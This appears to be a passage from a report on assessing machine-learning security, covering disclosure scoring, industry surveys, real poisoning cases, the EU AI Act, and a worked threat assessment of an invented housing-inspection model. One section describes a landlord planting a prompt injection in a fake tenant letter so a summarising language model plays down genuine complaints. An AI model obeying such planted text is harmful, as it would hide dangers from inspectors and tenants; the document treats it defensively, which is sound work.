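Spring and colleagues examined whether existing procedures for software flaws could handle flaws in machine learning. They followed a hypothetical flaw through six activities: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. Their first example was a weakness that the CERT Coordination Center had described in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. This weakness lets an attacker make such a classifier give almost any wrong answer.

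Spring and colleagues tried to rate this weakness with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for software flaws. Scorers are supposed to assume the reasonable worst case. An attacker might reach the model over a network, without a password or any action by the user, and the same algorithm might be steering a car. These assumptions produce the maximum score of 10.0. Spring and colleagues doubted the result and suspected that the scale was unsuitable. Proofpoint had used the same scale to give Proof Pudding a 3.7. The scores differ mostly because Proofpoint rated one product, while Spring and colleagues had to consider every possible use of an algorithm.

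Their second example was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two published models for detecting people. Here they could suggest specific remedies, such as infrared cameras or a rule about what people wear on the site. But they also noted that an attacker could defeat any trained model then known by knowing its defences. If the catalogue of software flaws numbered each such weakness, every new model would have an unrepaired flaw on record from its release.

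They made no firm recommendation for or against assigning the numbers, but their examples suggest that organisations should score a flaw in a particular system and setting, not in an algorithm. They also placed fairness outside security, so an organisation following their approach would have to examine a bias like the one in Rotterdam's model separately.

### What organisations have reported

The best-known early evidence about practice comes from Microsoft. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to a machine-learning developer and a person responsible for security, though in smaller organisations these were sometimes the same person.

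Twenty-two of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they did not have the right tools to secure their models. Only five of the 28 organisations had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was far more worried about phishing and ordinary malware than about attacks on models, which looked "futuristic" to them. Many analysts assumed that the large companies behind popular machine-learning software had already made it secure.

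Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would harm them most, and six said model theft. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain or on software dependencies, the kind that later hit LiteLLM's users. The sample included no start-ups, most of the organisations operated in the United States or Europe, and 22 were in sensitive fields such as finance and health care, so other organisations may have been even less prepared. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a shared collection of attacks modelled on ATT&CK, and ATLAS now provides one.

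Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, used an anonymous questionnaire to reach more people. They recruited 139 participants through their own contacts and online groups for practitioners, without paying them. Of these, 24 people, or 17.3%, said that someone had circumvented an AI system or workflow they worked with. When the researchers read the descriptions, they found far fewer clear attacks on machine learning:

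| Description given | Replies |
|---|---|
| Attack on machine learning | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack | 4 |
| Too vague or missing | 9 |

Even the five replies are uncertain. Two were about errors in self-driving cars that may not have been deliberate. Another described job applicants who sent spam to improve their chances, which sounds like gaming the system. The most detailed reply was about workers hired to label training data, participant adversaries who felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work.

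Five replies out of 139 is 3.6%. In a random sample of this size, the true share could lie between about 1.5% and 8%, but this sample was not random. People interested in security may have been more likely to answer, while about 35 participants were academics without industry experience, which could have lowered the number of incidents. The survey also included a made-up threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the finished model. Participants rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern, so concern about an attack is an unreliable sign that someone has experienced it.

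Later figures are larger but measure different things. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* studied 600 organisations that had all suffered a data breach, so its figures do not apply to organisations in general. Of the 600, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had suffered one. Of those that reported one, 97% lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. IBM also sells security services. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 AI incidents for 2024, 56% more than in the previous year. That count comes from public reports and includes harms such as fake intimate images, so it does not measure how often people attack models.

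### Whether real attackers use researchers' methods

Many academic attacks compute a gradient, which measures how a small change in each input would alter a model's output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that people who attack systems for gain seldom do this, because easier methods work. They examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector and found mostly simple tricks, such as altered company logos. They also noted that a real product usually has other defences around its model, so an attack that fools only the model may achieve nothing.

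Spring and colleagues had made the related criticism that researchers, to keep the mathematics manageable, often assume an attacker can change an input only slightly. On a real computer, someone who can alter a file can usually alter all of it and has no reason to stop at a small change.

The few real poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe were also simple. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and the company withdrew it within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to Gmail to mislead its spam filter. Someone also caused VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, to misclassify one kind of ransomware by submitting many similar samples of it. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders supplied, and the attackers exploited this by supplying large amounts of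 it.

The main objection is that sophisticated attacks may go unnoticed. A carefully altered file that passes as harmless leaves little trace, unlike a spam campaign of millions of e-mails. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect attacks on machine learning, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. The objection applies less strongly to the study of phishing pages, because those pages had already got past the detector and the researchers could inspect them.

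Model extraction may be an exception to the general pattern. If Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese companies are correct, competitors have used, on a very large scale, a method that academics had studied for years. Even so, the companies would only have needed to ask many questions and train on the answers. On present evidence, Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about most attackers, and an organisation with limited time should test easy methods first. Research on harder attacks is still useful because it shows what a patient attacker could do, and because published software can make a difficult method easy to use.

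### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Catalogues and scoring methods are voluntary, but Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will make some of this work a legal duty. It applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who may receive or keep welfare benefits. These systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use, though the Act sets no numerical minimum. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this.

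Robustness means that the system copes with errors and faults, including those from interaction with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. Rotterdam's yearly retraining had this problem, though the Act's rule on systems that continue to learn arguably doesn't cover retraining by staff.

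For cybersecurity, the system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The lapsed domain fits this wording well, but an insurer that submits accurate diagnosis codes does not, because it is authorised to submit them. Article 10 comes closer to addressing the problem of proxies, since it requires developers to examine their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. It does not require them to consider who could profit from changing the measurement.

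These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as welfare decisions, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

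## How to carry out an assessment, worked on an invented housing-inspection model

Catalogues of attack techniques leave an organisation to work out which attacks matter for its own system. An assessment can do that in nine steps:

1. Name who and what the assessment should protect, and from whom.
2. Draw the pipeline, including its people and contracts.
3. Mark the trust boundaries.
4. For every input, record what it stands in for, who can change it, what the change costs them and how likely the owner is to notice.
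5. List what each output reveals, and to whom.
6. Rank the paths an attacker could take.
7. Test the worst ones.
8. Give every fix an owner.
9. Decide when to repeat the assessment.

Naming what to protect, drawing the system and marking trust boundaries are established practice in security and safety engineering, and a published metric helps with the ranking. The questions about inputs combine the exploitability test for proxies with lessons from the Medicare and Rotterdam cases. The step on owners is based on the Cline and LiteLLM compromises. Nobody has tested this combination of steps as a whole.

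The example is an invented city with 10,000 rental buildings. A model ranks them by how dangerous they are likely to be, and inspectors visit the top 500 each year. The model uses the number of complaints about a building, the landlord's repair records and tenants' letters. A language model summarises the letters and gives each building a severity score.

### Asking the people at risk

City officials might want to protect the inspection budget from dishonest landlords. Tenants would probably name their own safety first, and some may fear their landlord's reaction to a complaint more than a faulty boiler. An assessor who has never had such a landlord could easily overlook this fear.

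Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Participatory Threat Modelling* that experts build threat models from their own experience and leave out dangers they have not faced. Most threat models for smart homes, for example, ignore the possibility that the attacker is a current or former partner. The researchers held eight workshops, half of them online, with about 90 people in total. They asked participants what they wanted to protect and what made them feel threatened, then helped them improve their security settings.

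Participants mentioned stolen passwords and online banking, but often worried more about their reputation and about people they knew. One trans participant lived in a country that did not let them change their legal name. Their bank used that name, so every payment risked revealing that they were trans, even if the bank's software worked perfectly.

The workshops are good evidence that experts' lists have gaps, but they cannot show how common each threat is. Participants chose to come, and most had a relatively privileged education and were already fairly comfortable with technology. Many ran out of time before acting on the threats they had identified. The researchers do not call the study fully participatory because they designed the method without the participants.

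After a similar workshop with tenants, landlords and inspectors, the city could write down two aims: to keep the model from passing over dangerous buildings and to keep landlords from finding out who complained. The main adversary is a landlord with a valid account on the city's website. He knows which inputs the model uses and wants to avoid an inspection, but he cannot get into the city's computers.

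### Drawing the system and its boundaries

A diagram of the model's three inputs and ranked list is more useful if it also includes the clerk who scans the letters, the company that supplies the language model, the IT department that maintains the databases and the contractor that schedules inspections. It is also useful to note what the contracts allow, such as whether the supplier may replace the language model without telling the city.

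System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, helps find what is missing from such a diagram. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. A car-rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries with their engines off, the device disabled them, and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

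An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them. It then diagrams who controls what and what feedback they receive, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and works out what could cause each one. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes how analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard. In the housing case, the loss is an injured tenant and the hazard is a dangerous building that nobody inspects. One constraint might be that an inspector must respond within a day to any credible report of a gas leak, whatever the building's score.

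The diagram also shows a weak feedback loop. Between inspections, everything the city knows about a building comes from its landlord, who wants to avoid a fine, or from tenants, who may be afraid to write. Inspectors could correct false information, but they visit only buildings that already rank high. A landlord who gets his building off the list therefore avoids the visit that would have exposed him. The city could break this loop by choosing the buildings for 50 of its 500 inspections at random.

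A real Dutch case suggests that outsiders improve such diagrams. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a tool that helps a city's caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Eight people from the city administration, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices mapped the system around the tool. Their maps helped the researchers identify hazards that they could not have seen from the tool's entry in the city's public algorithm register alone, including wrongful denials of benefits and people's inability to contest them. The study was small and did not involve the tool's developers, and ombudsmen and campaigners spoke for welfare recipients.

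Some trust boundaries in the housing system are obvious, such as the web page where landlords upload repair records. Others lie inside the organisation. The city sends the finished ranking to the scheduling contractor as a spreadsheet, which anyone with a shared password can edit. The IT department can also change the model's inputs without touching the model. If it starts counting repairs as completed when landlords have only ordered them, hundreds of buildings could drop down the ranking overnight.

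In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) found this kind of gap at a Dutch bank that used machine learning to detect financial crime. The bank required several checks on a new version of the model, but not on a change to the data the model relied on. The data scientists had to keep in touch with the IT department to learn of such changes.

Dobbe and Wolters had first drawn up a list of 24 vulnerabilities from earlier research and grouped them under eight headings:

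- errors in specifying the system
- biased or wrong outputs
- misreading by users
- behaviour that changes in response to the model
- unplanned uses
- change over time
- effects on other processes
- unclear accountability

They then interviewed 18 people in late 2021 and early 2022, 11 connected with two banks and seven from regulators and civil society organisations. The headings make a useful checklist for a diagram, but the interviews took place before language models were in wide use, so the list needs additions to cover the housing system's letters.

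### What each input stands in for

| Input | Stands in for | Who can change it without changing the building | Cost to them | Chance that the city notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | Defects that tenants notice | A landlord who threatens tenants, or anyone who files false complaints | A conversation, or a few minutes per complaint | Low for threats, higher for many complaints from one sender |
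| Repair records | Defects that the landlord has fixed | The landlord, perhaps with a contractor's help | $300 for false paperwork | Almost none, because nobody checks |
| Severity score from letters | How serious the defects are | Anyone who writes in a tenant's name, or the language model's supplier | A few minutes for a letter | Low, unless staff compare summaries with letters |

The second column often needs more work than it seems. One of Dobbe and Wolters's interviewees, from a Dutch civil-rights organisation, described how a third party combined two datasets of working hours to look for fraud. One counted only hours on site, while the other also included preparation. The mismatch contributed to false accusations against workers, although each dataset was reasonable for its original purpose. In the housing system, one landlord might use "repair" to mean a new boiler, and another might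 use it for a plumber's visit.

The third column deserves attention because organisations tend to neglect it. At the two banks, hardly anyone mentioned that people might change their behaviour to influence a model. The Dutch central bank's representative told Dobbe and Wolters that the issue was very relevant but received little attention.

A false repair record is the clearest proxy attack because it improves the building's score without fixing the defect. Threatening tenants does the same by lowering the complaint count. Even without an attacker, the complaint count can be misleading, as medical spending was in the hospital programme. Tenants who speak little of the local language or fear eviction may complain less about equally bad conditions.

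A landlord can use false complaints to escape inspection by pushing other buildings up the list, because the city always inspects the same number. If his building ranks 495th, six others must overtake it before it leaves the top 500. That is a lot of effort to spare one building, but the six landlords he reports would face inspections they did not deserve.

The letters allow an attack on the pipeline itself. To save money, the city's software gives the language model all the letters about a building in one prompt. A landlord could send a letter in a tenant's name with a prompt injection that makes the model play down the real tenants' letters in its summary. If the software processed each letter separately and a simple program combined the scores, a planted letter could not change the summaries of the others. The planted letter could still distort its own score, so the program should use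 the highest severity score from any letter, not the average. Using the highest score makes exaggeration easier, so a person should read the letter behind any unusually high score.

### What the outputs reveal

Before each inspection, the city sends the landlord a notice that gives the language model's summary as the reason for the visit. The notice leaves out the tenant's name, but if it mentions mould in a child's bedroom and only one family in a building of eight flats has children, the landlord can work out who wrote in.

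The city can prevent this by giving only the legal grounds for the visit and having inspectors check the whole building. The landlord may still suspect from the visit that someone complained. Random inspections help a little to hide which visits follow complaints, though only one visit in ten would be random.

The ranking is also sensitive, because if the city published its list of 500 buildings at the start of the year, landlords who weren't on it would know they could postpone repairs. Publishing the results after the inspections would let residents judge the programme without telling landlords in advance which buildings will be inspected.

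### Ranking the paths

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, compare similar programs by how much each exposes to an attacker. They count the functions through which data enters or leaves, the communication channels and the stored data that outsiders can reach. An item counts for more if an attacker could do more damage with it, and for less if he must work harder to get access:

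$$\text{contribution} = \frac{\text{damage potential}}{\text{effort}}$$

The metric adds up the contributions separately for functions, channels and data. Suppose an assessor gives the page for uploading repair records a damage score of 3. Without a login, the effort is 1 and the page contributes 3 / 1 = 3. If the city requires a login that outsiders can hardly obtain, the effort rises to 4 and the page contributes 3 / 4 = 0.75. Assessors can use the metric to check whether a new version of a system exposes less than the old one.

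The researchers demonstrated the method on two mail servers and two file-transfer programs. They checked its steps with a survey of 20 system administrators and an analysis of two years of Microsoft security bulletins. These checks support their choice of what to count, but are weaker evidence that programs with lower scores suffer fewer attacks. The measurements were too low because the researchers lacked a tool to trace all the data that reaches a function indirectly. In the housing system, a letter reaches the ranking model indirectly, through the language model's summary.

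The larger difficulty for this city is that Manadhata and colleagues define effort as the work of obtaining access. A landlord already has an account, so a stronger login does not hinder him. The price of false paperwork and the risk of punishment hold him back, but the metric includes neither. The metric is therefore more useful for the shared spreadsheet than for the repair records.

An alternative is to discard paths that would not be worth an attacker's while and rank the rest by the harm they could do. Two assessors might estimate how many dangerous buildings each path would keep off the list in a year:

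| Path | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| False repair records | 60 | 40 |
| Threats that stop complaints | 30 | 150 |
| Letters that mislead the language model | 50 | 5 |
| Changes to the contractor's spreadsheet | 10 | 20 |

The assessors disagree about the greatest danger, but both place false repair records in the top two, so the city can start there. Their estimates for misleading letters differ by a factor of ten, which makes that path a good candidate for a quick test. Averaging them to 27.5 would have hidden the disagreement. The notice that exposes tenants needs its own entry, because retaliation against a family is not comparable with a missed inspection.

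There is little evidence on whether two teams would produce the same ranking. Bitton and colleagues' experts agreed fairly well, but they compared general features of attacks rather than each assessing a real system. In the workshop study, two researchers coded every document separately and settled their differences by discussion. They found five topics and eight themes that the initial analysis had missed. The initial analysis covered only the first workshop, so some of these may have come from the additional workshops rather than the second reader. It still makes sense to have two assessors work separately, mainly because one may notice a path the other missed.

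### Testing the worst paths

The assessors can test the repair records on a copy of the data. From the model's top 500, they take 50 buildings that inspectors have found dangerous, add a false repair record to each in turn and run the model again. If 30 of the 50 drop out of the top 500, the attack works about 60% of the time, though with so few buildings the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

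They can test the letters the same way, by planting letters in a copy of the system. Threats are harder to simulate, so the city would have to send inspectors to a random sample of buildings with few complaints. If these are as dangerous as buildings with many complaints, the complaint count is a poor proxy, whether because of threats or because tenants do not know how to complain.

The test should follow a building's data through to the inspector's screen. At the bank that detected financial crime, staff had not tested one of the models inside the case-management system that analysts used. Some of the first real alerts contained no transactions, according to Dobbe and Wolters.

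### How many repair records to check

Suppose an inspector who visits a dangerous building has an 80% chance of finding a violation that carries a $6,000 fine. A landlord near the top of the list then expects to lose 0.8 × 6,000 = $4,800. False paperwork costs him $300. If nobody checks the paperwork and it always gets the building off the list, he gains $4,500.

The city decides to audit a share *a* of the records, for instance by calling the plumber named on the invoice, and to impose a $20,000 penalty for falsification. Let *G* be the expected fine, *c* the cost of the false record and *F* the penalty. Let *s* be the chance that the false record works and *d* the chance that an audit recognises it. A landlord who cares only about money has no reason to cheat if

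$$a \ge \frac{sG - c}{dF}.$$

If *s* and *d* are both 1, the city must check at least (4,800 − 300) / 20,000 = 22.5% of the records. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Calculation | Minimum share to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4,500 / 20,000 | 22.5% |
| False record works 60% of the time | (2,880 − 300) / 20,000 | 12.9% |
| Convincing paperwork costs $1,300 | 3,500 / 20,000 | 17.5% |
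| City also recovers the avoided fine | 4,500 / 24,800 | 18.1% |
| Audit recognises 60% of false records | 4,500 / (0.6 × 20,000) | 37.5% |
| City can collect only $5,000 of the penalty | 4,500 / 5,000 | 90% |

The last row matters if a landlord owns each building through a company with few assets, which limits the penalty the city can collect. Once that penalty falls below $4,500, no amount of auditing will deter him. The city could then ask for proof that is harder to fake, or stop using repair records it has not verified. The 12.9% is also uncertain because it depends on the success rate. If the true rate is 72%, the city must audit 15.8%.

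With one record per building, auditing 22.5% means 2,250 audits a year, which cost $337,500 at $150 each. If 2% of honest landlords have lost the invoice or used a plumber who has since gone out of business, the audits also put about 45 of them at risk of a $20,000 penalty. These landlords need a chance to explain, perhaps by showing an inspector the repair.

The city can save most of this money because a landlord gains from a false record only if it moves the building off the list. For each building, the city can use the model to check whether it would have been in the top 500 without its repair record. Suppose this is true of 600 buildings. Auditing 22.5% of them takes 135 audits and costs $20,250, and the landlords who could gain from a false record face the same risk as before. About three honest landlords would have trouble proving their repairs.

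These targeted audits can miss a landlord who has also silenced his tenants. His building might stay off the list even without his false record, in which case it would not be among the 600. Random inspections would sometimes catch him, but they would hardly deter him. With 50 random visits among the 9,550 buildings outside the top 450, each building has about a 0.5% chance of a visit, which adds only $25 to the fines he can expect. Random visits are mainly useful for estimating how many dangerous buildings the city's model misses.

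### Controls that work against each other

To stop false complaints, the city could require tenants to prove their identity. Suppose it receives 1,000 complaints a month, of which 50 are false, and the check stops 45 of these but deters 100 genuine ones. The remaining complaints are slightly more reliable, but the model may perform worse, because the tenants who stay silent are likely to include those without papers or with the most threatening landlords. A form that demands official identification could also expose someone, as the bank did when it used a trans customer's legal name.

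A gentler check is to post a code to the flat and ask the tenant to enter it with the complaint. Anyone faking complaints from 20 flats would then need access to 20 letterboxes. This doesn't work for a tenant whose landlord controls the post, so the city should also let a tenants' association or a doctor vouch for a complaint.

Secrecy and accountability also conflict. Dobbe and Wolters's interviewees gave the same two arguments that arose over welfare-fraud models. The central bank's representative worried that money launderers would evade a model they understood, while Amnesty International's representative wanted people to know when a model uses characteristics they cannot change. In the housing model, the worry about evasion applies to repair records, and the argument for disclosure applies to a building's age.

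The compromise suggested for Rotterdam would also work here. The city would publish the model's inputs, give an auditor full access, and keep the weights and cut-off secret. It should also publish the audit rate and the penalty, because audits cannot deter landlords who do not know about them.

Keeping logs conflicts with privacy. To investigate a suspicious summary, the city needs the original letter, the version of the language model and a record of who opened or changed the file. But letters about damp or broken lifts often mention illnesses and disabilities, and a permanent archive of them would be a tempting target. The other bank in Dobbe and Wolters's study, which used a model to choose customers for marketing e-mails, overwrote its final selection every week. That limited what it stored but made it harder to reconstruct why a customer had received an e-mail.

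For the housing system, the city could delete letters once the period for appeals has passed and keep only the scores, model versions and access records for longer. A checksum of each letter would let the city verify a copy that a tenant produces later. But the city could no longer reread old letters to look for a pattern of manipulation.

Privacy rules can also stop an organisation from finding discrimination. The bank's data scientists wanted to test whether their crime-detection model used proxies for ethnicity and origin, but the interviewees said data protection law prevented it. The city in the housing example would also have to check whether the law allows it to test if its model neglects buildings where many migrants live. It could ask an outside body to run the test and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists.

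### Owners and dates

Each fix needs one named person, a deadline and a test that shows whether it worked. Otherwise it can be listed but not carried out, as happened with the revocation of LiteLLM's leaked key. At the bank that sent marketing e-mails, nobody had officially defined who was responsible for the model and its output. In the housing system, the head of inspections could be responsible for audits, the IT manager for processing letters separately and a city lawyer for the wording of notices.

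Dobbe and Wolters warn that too much emphasis on blame can make staff reluctant to report weaknesses. The person who can carry out a fix should therefore own it, even if someone else caused the problem. The owner also needs a budget. An IT manager can't process letters separately if the supplier contract doesn't cover the extra requests.

The city could repeat the whole assessment every year and review the affected parts whenever it adds an input, changes a data definition or raises its fines. A new version of the language model should also trigger a review, so the contract must require the supplier to announce new versions. The crime-detection team checked every month whether the distribution of its model's inputs had changed. The city could watch its housing data for a similar change, such as a rise in the share of buildings with completed repairs from 30% to 45% while inspectors find as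 many defects as before.

### Whether the assessment is worth its cost

Full STPA is demanding for a small organisation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and notes that engineers use it mainly for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says beginners need training and practice with a qualified instructor. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal way to write accident scenarios, partly because new users may get stuck on that step.

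Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA costs much less than older methods and finds more, but they are promoting their own method, so the claim needs independent support. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google that provides some evidence that the effort can be modest. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate relies on hindsight, and Google has far more engineers than a city housing department.

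The nine steps do not require a full STPA. Suppose three people each spend ten days on the housing assessment at $600 a day, or $18,000 in total. At $400 per inspection, the assessment pays for itself if it redirects 45 visits, or 9% of the year's total, from safe buildings to dangerous ones. On either assessor's estimates, better control of false repair records alone could redirect most of those 45 visits. This calculation leaves out the cost of the fixes, including $20,250 a year for targeted audits, and the injuries that earlier repairs would prevent.

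A town that inspects only 50 buildings a year spends $20,000 on inspections and could not justify an $18,000 assessment. Its staff could still spend an afternoon filling in the table of inputs with an inspector and a few tenants. This would show them that nobody checks the repair records, and calling the plumbers named on ten invoices would cost about $1,500.
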